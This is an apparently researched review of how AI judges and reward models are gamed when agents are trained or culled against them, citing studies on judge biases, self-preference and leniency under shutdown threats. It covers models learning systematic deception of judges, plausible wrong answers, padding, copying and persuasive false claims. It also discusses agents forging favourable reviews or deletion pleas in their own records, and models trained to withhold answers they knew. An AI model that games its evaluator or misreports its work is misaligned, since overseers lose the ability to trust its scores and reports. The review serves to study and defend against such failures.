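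The third condition is harder to check, because a judge may reward a feature on one kind of task and penalise it on another. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven kinds of cue on questions from nine benchmarks. One of their judges was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, which marked answers out of ten. Adding academic-style citations to answers raised its average mark on four benchmarks and lowered it on five, never by more than about 0.2. Adding a sentence saying that the answer had been carefully revised raised the average mark on all nine, by between 0.41 and 1.15. A note that 92 percent of reviewers had found the answer helpful lowered the average mark on all nine, so an agent that praised itself in this way would be at a disadvantage with this judge.

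The claim of careful revision also meets the fourth condition, since an agent can add the sentence without revising anything. The sentence raised marks by about 0.8 on average. Suppose agents' marks otherwise have a standard deviation of 1.5, roughly the figure in this experiment, and a loop keeps the top half of agents each round. While the sentence is rare, an agent that uses it has about a 70 percent chance of surviving a round, instead of 50 percent. In a large population, the share of agents using it would grow from 5 percent to half in about eight rounds. In a population of twenty, however, a single agent with the sentence would have a 30 percent chance of being eliminated in the first round.

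Across the seven judges that Xu and colleagues tested, unfavourable cues lowered marks by an average of 0.36 to 0.94, while favourable ones raised them by only 0.02 (for GPT-4.1) to 0.24, even leaving out the two kinds that tended to backfire. The most damaging cue for Llama-3.1-8B was a note that 87 percent of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. An agent has no reason to write such a note about its own work, so the largest effects in an audit may be irrelevant to selection.

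### Where a bias lies inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also examined the internal states of three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for unaltered answers formed a tight cluster, and those for most answers with added cues lay well outside it. The direction of the shift depended on the cue, and each kind of bias involved only three to five dimensions.

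To test whether these directions affect the marks, the researchers steered the judge. At one layer, they replaced the internal state h with

h + αv

where v is the direction associated with a bias and α is the strength of the push. Pushing the state for a clean answer along v changed its mark in the way the cue would have. Pushing the state for an altered answer the opposite way brought its mark back close to the original. A random direction of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias fell in between, which suggests that the biases overlap but are partly separate.

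These tests covered only three unfavourable cues, and the researchers estimated the directions from answers whose marks had changed by at least two points. They claim only what they call interventional sufficiency, meaning that a push along v is enough to change the mark. The judge may normally produce biased marks in another way.

There is some justification for calling such biases perceptual, because the cue changes how the judge represents the answer before the judge produces a mark. Given one answer with an unfavourable cue and one without, a program that read the judge's internal state could tell them apart about 97 percent of the time. Given one answer that would lose marks and one that wouldn't, a simple predictor picked correctly only 82 percent of the time on benchmarks it had not seen. The judge's internal state therefore registers many cues that don't affect its marks, much as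 the ears of female *randi* frogs are sensitive to a sound that the females don't prefer.

But "perceptual" also suggests that the judge mistakes a padded answer for a more informative one, which these experiments don't establish. The judge may recognize the padding and reward it anyway. Ye and colleagues found a judge that explicitly based its choice on an answer's references, although they were fake. This looks more like a poor standard than a failure of perception. The distinction hardly matters for selection, since the trait spreads either way.

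### Self-preference

A judge that favours its own writing would help candidates that use the same underlying model or imitate the judge's style. Ye and colleagues compared the marks judges gave their own answers with the marks other judges gave the same answers. GPT-4-Turbo's marks for its own answers were 9 percent higher, and ChatGPT's were 17 percent lower. But a judge that gives everyone high marks would also appear to favour itself on this measure.

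In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a better test and applied it to 20 models. Each model answered the same 100 questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked all the answers out of ten. Two answers counted as equally good if their average marks differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with every pair shown in both orders. They measured self-preference as how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a designated answer when both came from other models.

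LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest self-preference of the 20 models, at 0.307. It consistently chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, choosing its own answers in 19.3 percent of pairs against a baseline of 42.2 percent. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three were close to neutral. A candidate that writes like the judge could therefore be at a disadvantage under some judges.

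The test depends on the two markers' judgements of which answers are equally good. Human experts sorted some deliberately difficult cases into groups of similar quality, and their groupings agreed with the markers on 79.8 percent of pairs. Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences for length or style. However, the baseline comes from other models' answers, so if a judge favours short paragraphs and also writes them, the test will still count that as self-preference. This is a problem for testing whether a judge favours its own answers because they are its own. It matters less for predicting selection, because a candidate can also write short paragraphs.

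Much of what earlier studies called self-preference may be ordinary bad judgment. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) examined cases where a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and then voted for it over a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from another model and measured how much the judge's support fell. On average, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference remained. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 32.9 percent chance of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. The largest Qwen2.5 model, however, still favoured its own wrong answers on the same problems by 20 percentage points.

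This correction implies a bigger problem for a culling loop, because any candidate can benefit when a judge accepts wrong answers to questions the judge can't solve, while only some can benefit from a judge's preference for its own writing.

One explanation for the remaining self-preference is that judges favour text that is predictable to them, much as Renoult and Mendelson propose that animals like what their brains process easily. Perplexity measures this predictability, and is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own answers with other models' answers of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable answers, self-preference measured 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on medical ones, where 1 means no bias. Predictability alone therefore doesn't explain the programming result.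 Self-preference was stronger when judges recognised their own work.

A judge can favour a model's style without being that model. Fein and colleagues found biases towards the styles of particular models in reward models, which produce only scores and write no answers of their own.

If all the agents in a population run on one model, they mostly share its style, so a self-preferring judge has little variation to select from. The bias matters more if the loop can change which model an agent uses, or if a rewrite can add an instruction to imitate the judge. A loop that can choose any model might settle on the judge's own without any gain in quality.

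### Judges that gather their own evidence

A judge that can run code or query a database should be harder to fool. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four such judges resist confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already expects. The judges decided whether agents had completed tasks such as repairing software or moving data between databases, and automatic tests provided the correct verdicts. The researchers added a false note to the judges' instructions saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

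The note overturned up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the kind of task. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned about 10 percent. In one case, a judge confirmed, as it had without the note, that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still failed the agent.

Three models, including one of the four judges, compared how the judges behaved with and without the note. In 67 to 75 percent of the harmful reversals by two Claude models, the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert. Smaller models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, but this could be because unclear cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

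A candidate cannot control a note in the judge's instructions, but an agent might be able to write a similar one into its own record of the work. When the researchers placed a note in that record, it had about half as much effect as one in the instructions. Notes claiming failure also generally overturned more verdicts than notes claiming success, so an agent that invented a favourable review would probably gain less than the headline figure suggests. The exception was software repair, where false claims of success overturned more verdicts.

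The results also affect how well checking can keep signals honest, because only a lower mark deters forgery, and a judge may penalise far fewer forgeries than it finds. In the example of invented sources, forging stopped being an advantage once the judge penalised more than about 28 percent of forgeries. A judge that found half of them but overrode its own finding in two out of five of those cases would penalise only 30 percent.

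### Leniency when low scores have consequences

In a culling loop, the judge's low marks lead to deletion. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a judge about such consequences changes its verdicts. Three open models labelled the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence in their instructions saying either that low-scoring models would be retrained or that they would be permanently shut down.

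The judges generally became more lenient. On one set of borderline answers, the threat of shutdown reduced the share that Qwen2.5-72B labelled unsafe from 38.7 to 33.3 percent. The largest effect on this set came from a sentence saying that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users, which reduced DeepSeek-R1-32B's share from 33.1 to 23.3 percent. Strictness would have made more sense there, so the judges may have been reacting to any mention of high stakes rather than trying to protect the model under review.

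The average effect was small. Gupta and colleagues report mean falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points on two sets of safety questions, but averaging their detailed results for the threat of shutdown gives falls of only about 1 to 2 points, and the judges assessed some kinds of answer more strictly. On a third set of questions, two of the judges became noticeably stricter about refusals to answer.

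Under the threat of shutdown, Qwen2.5-72B passed 5.3 points more of the borderline answers and 2.7 points more of the clearly safe ones, narrowing the gap between their pass rates from 28.7 to 26.0 points. In a culling loop, the smaller gap would slightly weaken selection against borderline work but wouldn't reverse it.

People who run a loop can leave the consequences of a verdict out of the judge's instructions. An agent might put them back by ending its report with a plea that a low mark will get it deleted. Such a plea would be easy to produce and heritable, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test one written by a candidate. Its effect might also be hard to detect from the judge's reasoning. A keyword search of 4,560 records of DeepSeek-R1-32B's reasoning found no mention of the consequences, even though its verdicts had changed.

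### What audits miss

An audit that adds a feature to an answer doesn't show whether selection would ever produce that feature. The feature may be hard to produce by rewriting an agent's instructions, or the rewrites may lead to a real improvement first. Audits also usually test one amount of one feature at a time, so they can't show where the judge's response levels off or how features work in combination.

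Predicting whether quality would fall requires measuring more than the judge's bias. In the model of the market reports, audits estimate b, the credit the judge gives for padding. They do not estimate c, the harm the padding does, or how much the agents vary in padding and real quality. The same judge could therefore be safe in one selection loop and harmful in another. Experiments that train or select candidates against a frozen judge test the whole process.

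Selection can also find biases that no auditor thought to list. Some newer methods search for these biases automatically. *BiasScope* (2026) describes one that alters answers using known biases and collects the judge's explanations of its mistakes. A second model looks for new biases in these explanations. The method keeps those that pass a further test, then repeats the process. *RewardExplainer* (2026) reports another method, which identified six possible exploits of one reward model from only 50 pairs of answers. They included needless elaboration and prestigious language, but also putting numbers on uncertainty, which people would often regard as good practice.

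These searches still begin with answers someone has already collected. A rare feature is unlikely to appear among 50 pairs, and if it did, it would hardly affect an average. A culling loop builds on its highest scorers, so it can reach answers unlike any in the audit.

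## Experiments that train or select against a frozen judge

Most experiments that test the whole process use reinforcement learning, usually GRPO. Training makes the better-scored answers more probable at the expense of the others, much as a culling loop keeps the better-scored agents and removes the rest. A habit that earns undeservedly high scores should therefore spread in both.

These experiments are better evidence of which traits a judge rewards than of how many rounds of culling those traits would need to spread. In training, all the answers come from one set of weights, so a habit that earns marks on one question can spread at once to the others, whereas an agent passes a new instruction only to its own copies. Training also uses many more judgments. A run of 150 steps with 64 answers per step uses 9,600, while culling twenty agents for thirty rounds uses 600. Luck also matters more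 in a small population, where one bad mark can eliminate the only agent with a useful instruction.

### School mathematics with hidden answers

Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics. A judge that never saw the correct answers assessed whether each solution's final answer was right, and the more strongly it leaned towards yes, the higher the reward. Every few training steps, Wang tested the model on 200 other problems and marked its solutions against the correct answers. Wang tried twelve pairings of these models with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and ran each pairing two to four times.

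The table shows the seven judges used to train the smaller model. Discrimination is the chance that the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one before training began, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The fooled share is the rise in the judge's rate of false passes during training, as a fraction of the rise that would have taken it to 100 percent.

| Judge | Discrimination | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Final fooled share | Steps until fooled share reached 0.3 |
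|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.99 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.98 | 14 |
| Llama 3B | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.83 | 19 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.85 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.82 | 17 |
| Llama 8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.67 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.37 | 49 |

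Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance rose from 0.57 to 0.91, but average accuracy did not exceed its starting level in any test. Under the two smallest judges, accuracy fell sharply while the judges came to accept almost everything. The larger model started with higher accuracy but followed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.43 under the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and stayed at 0.61 under the 7-billion-parameter one.

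Wang then repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 9.6. No judge had produced a clear gain for this model, so its lack of progress was due to the judges, not the training method. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the best judge doesn't count against that judge. However, the smaller model still scored 0.32 after 150 steps with the correct answers as the reward, so its collapse under the weak judges counts against them.

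The accuracy of the answers written during training rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings, for example from 0.24 to 0.39 for the smaller model under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. During training, a model picks its words partly at random, which spoils many solutions it would otherwise get right, and training reduced this randomness. In the four rising pairings that Wang checked, the answers the model gave without randomness had hardly improved. Someone who checked only the training answers might therefore have overestimated how well the judges were working. People who use randomly sampled answers would still have benefited for a while, but the accuracy of the training answers later fell.

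### What the judges accepted

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted the solution and gave it a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

This is typical of the answers that fooled the judges. An AI agent classified the first error in 220 of them and found a wrong plan in 127 (a missing step, for instance), an arithmetic slip in 54, and a misread quantity in 28. Most of the answers were fluent and confident, and in 11 of the 12 pairings they were shorter on average than the wrong answers that the judge rejected. Arithmetic slips made up 10 of the 40 answers that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 9 of the 40 that fooled the 7-billion-parameter one, so the weaker judges weren't simply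 worse at checking sums.

The models already wrote answers like these before any training against a judge, and the judges accepted 16 to 56 percent of the wrong ones. Training only had to make an existing kind of answer more common, which probably explains why the judges' false passes rose so quickly. In the table, the fooled share reached 0.3 after about 800 to 3,200 answers.

Rare exploits should take longer, and some may never spread. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a 2026 study of model judges as rewards, links an exploit's success in training to how often the model already produces it. The number of rewarded exploits per step is roughly

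answers per step × share containing the exploit × chance that the judge accepts it

The exploits in this study were short strings containing no solution, such as gibberish or the opening words of an argument. If a model produces one 4 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 10 percent of the time, training rewards it about once per step, or 300 times over the planned run. A deliberately flawed judge had been exploited at about that rate of reward. Under another judge, two kinds of string would have received fewer than 0.17 rewards per step, and the researchers didn't think a training run was worthwhile. An audit that measures only how often a judge accepts a string therefore omits how often the model produces it.

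### The judge's skill or its lead over the model

Across the 12 pairings, judges with better discrimination were fooled less deeply (correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests because the pairings share models and judges. Within each family, the larger judge was also fooled less, but size was a poor predictor across families. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all paired with the same model, had final fooled shares of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

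Researchers disagree about whether exploitation depends on the judge's own skill or on its lead over the model it judges. Wang quotes Kenton and colleagues, who argue that exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model. If they are right, a company would need a better judge every time it improved its agents. A good judge should stay about as safe as it was if exploitation depends on the judge's own skill instead.

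Two of the pairings favour the second view. The 3-billion judge was about six times the size of the 0.5-billion model, and the 7-billion judge was about five times the size of the 1.5-billion model. The first judge also had the larger lead in measured skill, but its fooled share reached 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner. Wang also trained the 1.5-billion model against a 0.6-billion judge and found no sign that being smaller than the model made the judge easier to fool. But this judge solved the problems about as well as the model, so it wasn't clearly weaker. It was also fooled about twice as fast as a Llama judge with almost the same discrimination, a difference that skill alone doesn't explain.

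Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and both models did poorly on the problems. Kenton and colleagues also found that an already weak judge was exploited faster when it was made weaker, which is consistent with both explanations.

It is also unclear how well an exploit found against one judge works on others. Answers that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, while answers that fooled the larger Qwen judges partly fooled it. The self-judging study found strong transfer to an unused judge, but false passes disappeared when judges first committed to their own answers.

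### When a strict judge teaches refusal

Raising a judge's passing threshold reduces false passes but also makes the judge reject more good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained models on factual questions against judges with different thresholds. At the default threshold, training left each model with 7 to 19 rewarded wrong answers per 100 training questions. At a much stricter threshold, it left about one, but the models also learned to decline questions. On new questions, they withheld 20 to 44 answers per 100 that they knew.

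The judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, most of the others also rejected it 61 to 88 percent of the time, compared with 16 to 36 percent when that judge accepted it. A vote among several judges would therefore restore few of the wrongly rejected answers. In a culling loop, a judge like this could remove agents with unusual but correct knowledge and keep those that say little, even if it were almost impossible to fool.

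A judge can also fail by giving nearly every answer the same verdict. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used four checking models to reward a medical question-answering agent. Whether the agent could learn from a checker depended on how the checker's verdicts were distributed during training, not on its accuracy in earlier tests. If all the answers in a group receive the same verdict, none scores above average, so training doesn't make any of them more likely. A culling loop with such a judge would delete agents at random.

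### Rewards for jargon and supported sentences

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. A hand-written formula, rather than a model, supplied the reward. It adjusted each answer's number of citations, number of legal terms and length for their normal ranges, then added them with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3.

Citations rose from an average of 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08, and length from 107 to 193 words. Accuracy on 320 questions fell from 0.500, which is no better than guessing, to 0.072. A score that far below guessing means that most answers contained no readable yes or no. Accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by the share of those answers that are right:

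before training: 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500

after training: 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072

The fall of 0.43 therefore came entirely from missing answers. The formula rewarded longer answers up to about 308 words, but the model had to stop after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most answers hit that limit before the final line, where the yes or no belonged. After training, the model answered only about 35 questions, too few to show whether its legal reasoning had changed.

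A language model judge that saw the question would probably penalise a legal opinion with no conclusion, so the study is best read as a limiting case in which the score depends only on ornaments. It still shows that ornaments can do harm by taking up space, even if they are harmless in themselves. A culling loop with a word limit could have the same problem.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, did use a model to supply the reward, but a narrow one. Their models answered questions from retrieved passages, and a small checking model decided whether the passages supported each sentence. The reward was the share of sentences that passed. With ρ as the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a as the pass rates for copied sentences and for those the model wrote itself, the reward is

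R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

People checked one set of answers and found support for 98.1 percent of the copied sentences and 87.8 percent of the others. At those rates, a model that switched from writing all its sentences to copying them all would raise its reward from 0.878 to 0.981 without getting better at writing supported sentences.

Training made Qwen3.5-9B copy more. The share of its words copied verbatim rose from 38.8 to 72.8 percent, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Its reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 percent, while its score for giving the expected facts fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The checker correctly judged the copied sentences to be supported, but the reward didn't measure whether the answer was complete or useful.

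Penalties led the model to other shortcuts. When the researchers penalised divergence from the original model, copying stayed near its old level, but refusals rose from 6.1 to 14.7 percent and answers became shorter and emptier. When they penalised copying directly, the model declined 64.5 percent of the questions. Only a reward that scored each sentence separately, and gave no credit to copied or empty ones, avoided these shortcuts in every test.

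Scoring whole answers makes the problem worse, because a bad sentence gets rewarded when the rest of the answer is good. Among the sentences in the untrained models' answers whose likelihood GRPO would have changed, it would have made 75.5 percent of well-supported original sentences more likely, but also 72.0 percent of copied ones and 58.8 percent of those so empty that they needed no evidence. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits beside a useful one. A culling loop selects whole agents, so a line that asks for padding can spread because another line in the same prompt improves the analysis.

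*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested what happens when a check can detect only one kind of fault. Models explained a decision by citing the features that determined it. An exact method could score every explanation, but the reward came from deliberately weakened versions of that method. One version checked only whether the cited features were enough to produce the decision, so extra citations never lowered the score. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. The weakened score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

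### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n tests how well a judge selects from answers a model already produces. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot requests. Choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21.0 percent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

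The judge looked better by the usual measure, with a correlation of 0.47 between its scores and the reference scores supplied with the data across all the answers. But most of the variation was between requests, since some requests get good answers from every model. Best-of-n picks among answers to the same request, and there the correlation was only 0.27. If scores followed a bell curve and never tied, the share of the possible improvement captured would equal this correlation, so we could expect 27 percent at most. Ties reduced the share further. GPT-5 could give any mark from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 marks and scored two-thirds of the pairs equally.

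On 7,000 pairs of answers, comparing the answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. Both figures are inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. The advantage was less consistent when Landesberg tested choices among four answers.

The judge's choices were only slightly better than random, but none of this is exploitation. In a culling loop where all the agents report on the same subject, a judge this weak would make progress slow and survival depend a lot on luck. It would also slow the spread of any trait that only slightly improves a report, which could let a trait that the judge strongly overrates spread with little competition.

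Judges may do worse with longer records of work. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents and found that they were less accurate when picking a verified run from a set with 4 to 7 flawed ones than when comparing it with one flawed run at a time. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since guessing succeeds half the time with two runs but only 20 percent of the time with five and about 12 percent with eight. Accuracy fell most when the judges had to compare how the agents had worked, which meant following reasoning and tool use through several long records.

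Selecting from large pools of answers reduced correctness in only a few tests. Gui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics problems and had four reward models score them. None of the eight combinations of model and problem set showed a clear decline in correctness at larger pool sizes when the models saw the questions. When one model scored answers to the harder set without seeing the questions, correctness peaked at a pool of 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder removed the clear decline, so the unfamiliar layout may have mattered more than the missing question.

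### Judges that reason, and checks that share their weaknesses

Many tasks have no correct answers to hold back as a check, so researchers use a stronger judge instead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to reproduce the scores of a much larger one. Some gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. On a fixed set of answers, both kinds agreed closely with the large judge.

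Models trained against judges that scored answers without reasoning first soon earned higher marks from those judges and lower marks from the large judge. Models trained against reasoning judges earned high marks from both their own judges and the large one. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that these models had learned a systematic way of deceiving judges instead of doing what the user had asked. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model using it outscored several of the strongest commercial models of the time at creative writing.

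The large judge had set the standard for the small judges, so they may have inherited its blind spots as well as its good judgment. In any case, it was no longer a useful check. The reasoning judges were harder to exploit in simple ways, and the models that eventually exploited them found a method that worked more widely. The judges' agreement with the large judge on ordinary answers did not predict either result.

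*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a stricter check. Its training judges marked answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. Three stronger judges from different companies then marked the same answers, and a point counted only if all three agreed. This exposes points that a training judge awarded wrongly, but not faults in the rubric. The study found that even strong judges using a rubric favoured some answers that judges without one rated worse overall.

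Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead built known biases into a judge and found that training exploited them. Knowing the biases in advance makes it possible to recognise the exploits, though planted biases may be easier to find than a judge's natural ones.

### Winning over simulated audiences

The training in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) was closer to culling. Two open models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and an audience of 20 characters, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, voted for one. The researchers discarded the losing versions and trained the model to write more like the winning ones. Another training method also taught the model to predict the audience's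 comments.

A second model, GPT-4o, then compared the messages with the original descriptions and checked for false or harmful content. The table shows the results of training only on winners. A win rate of +5 means the trained model won 55 percent of contests against its untrained version.

| Task and model | Change in win rate (points) | Messages with false claims, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
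| Sales, Qwen | +0.1 | 0.9 → 1.4 |
| Sales, Llama | +6.3 | 2.3 → 2.4 |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 |
| Elections, Llama | +4.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.4 | 1.7 → 4.0 |
| Social media, Llama | +2.8 | 7.8 → 6.6 |

El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience makes models less honest. False claims became more common in five of the six rows, but the increases don't correspond closely to gains in win rate. Qwen's sales pitches made more false claims but won no more often, while Llama's won more often with hardly any increase in false claims. The sales rates are based on 1,024 products, so Qwen's increase amounts to about five more pitches with false claims.

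The paper's headline figures overstate how closely winning is linked to deception. It pairs a 6.3 percent rise in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from training on winning messages alone and the deception figure from training that also used comments. Its election figures pair the rise in votes for one model with the rise in disinformation for the other. The strongest evidence for the link comes from Qwen on social media, where training with comments raised the win rate by 7.5 points and nearly tripled the share of posts with false claims, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the effect of selecting winners from that of further training.

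People also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the model's win rate with the simulated audience. The training had therefore made the descriptions more persuasive to people, not just to GPT-4o-mini. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the company wants. The judge was accurate if the company wants only sales. But the company may also want the descriptions to be honest, and neither the simulated buyers nor the real ones were checking for that.

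### Ornaments and plausible errors

The traits that spread in these experiments differ in how easily someone could notice them.

| Source of the reward | What became more common | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges of school mathematics | Fluent solutions with a wrong step | Correct answers |
| Formula counting citations, legal terms and words | Jargon, length and missing conclusions | Reading a few answers |
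| Model checking support for each sentence | Copying and very short answers | Comparison with the sources |
| Weakened check on cited features | Unnecessary citations | The exact check |
| Simulated buyers, voters and readers | Persuasive claims, some of them false | Comparison with the facts supplied |

The citations and legal terms, like the confident summary in the market reports, are ornaments, visible and countable features that are separate from the substance of the answer. Some ornaments have no apparent meaning. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models, trained on their own verdicts, that inserted stray symbols and fragments of other languages into English stories.

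The wrong mathematics solutions have no such added mark. They look like the correct solutions because the judge rewarded that appearance. A few of Wang's models did also add such a mark. Under Llama judges, they replaced the ending they had been taught with "The answer is", a phrase Llama models often use. In one run, wrong answers fooled the judge 95 percent of the time in the new format and 81 percent in the old one.

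Exploitation can also change the content of the work. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), an optimizer adjusted the instructions and code around a model that proposed hypotheses about machine learning, to raise a judge's score. The score rose, but the share of hypotheses that agreed with recorded experiments fell by 46 to 68 percent. The researchers suspected that the judge was favoring the style of the explanations, so they removed the explanations. The judge still preferred the new hypotheses in four of six comparisons, because it rated them as more novel. This was a single run of one optimizer. Still, novelty is a trait people often want, and an audit for padding or flattery would miss it.

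Ornaments can be filtered. *MEMENTO* (2026), which describes a system for agents that work with long texts, found that training often exploited its judge. To counter this, it screened answers for hedging, ambiguity, special symbols and excessive length before grading them, and used a different judge for the final evaluation. This screening would not catch arithmetic errors, such as the solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

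Training can make errors more common because a tendency to write plausible but careless solutions can build up in the model's weights without anyone describing it. A loop that rewrites an agent's instructions has to express a trait in words. "Cite more authorities" is easy to write and copy, but few rewrites would tell an agent to make convincing mistakes. Culling prompts might therefore favour ornaments more than these experiments suggest, although an instruction to be brief or skip checking could produce plausible errors indirectly.

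## Experiments on populations of agents, prompts and skills

The most favourable case for selecting on a model judge's scores alone is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who evolved populations of four candidates. Their judge, GPT-4o, was much more capable than the small model that wrote the candidates. Another agent first split each request into separate requirements, such as giving a chart a title, and the judge decided whether each one was met. A candidate's score was the share of requirements it met, rather than an overall mark from the judge.

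Zhao and colleagues' main result is a rise from 39.9 to 61.9 percent in the requirements met on DevAI, a set of software projects, but the lower figure is the score of a rival system, GPT-Pilot. The best candidates in their own starting populations already met 48.5 percent, so three rounds of evolution added 13.4 points. Over the same rounds, the share of projects solved completely fell from 3.6 to 1.8 percent. This is consistent with a fall from two projects to one out of 55, which could easily be chance, but meeting more requirements did not lead to more finished projects.

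The judge agent gave the final scores on BigGen, a test of reasoning and planning, where the average rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, and on a set of chart-drawing tasks, where it rose from 46 to 60 out of 100. If the same judge picks the winners and then grades them, its grades should rise whether or not the work improves. The chart scores are somewhat better evidence, because they measured similarity to a reference picture. The researchers name no grader for DevAI or for InfoBench, a test of following complicated instructions. On InfoBench's harder questions, the share of answers meeting every constraint rose from 72 to 95 percent.

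Evolution doesn't seem to have favored longer answers, a common way to exploit an AI judge. The average InfoBench answer on the harder questions had 2,025 characters before evolution and 1,987 afterward. The judge also gave consistent scores when the researchers added noise to the charts or made its word choice more random, though a consistent judge can still be biased.

A run this short can't rule out exploitation. If each round keeps at least one candidate unaltered, three rounds produce at most 13 candidates for a task. An exploit that turned up independently in 1 percent of candidates would have only a 12 percent chance of appearing. Each candidate was also an answer to a single task, so an exploit found on one task couldn't spread to the next. A more common exploit could have spread within the three rounds, but without an independent check, it would have looked like an improvement.

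### How false passes keep bad skills alive

Skills last longer than answers, because an agent can use the same skill on many tasks. In *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a single model, Claude Opus 4.7, built a library of skills over 100 rounds of difficult Python problems. The model wrote new skills from groups of similar failures, chose at most one skill for each problem, and removed skills that did badly. Its success rate on 40 problems set aside for testing rose from 26 to 58 percent, averaged over three runs. The rate hardly changed when the researchers stopped the model from using the skills.

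Automatic tests decided whether each solution passed. After 100 uses, the system gave a skill the score

(successes − failures)/uses

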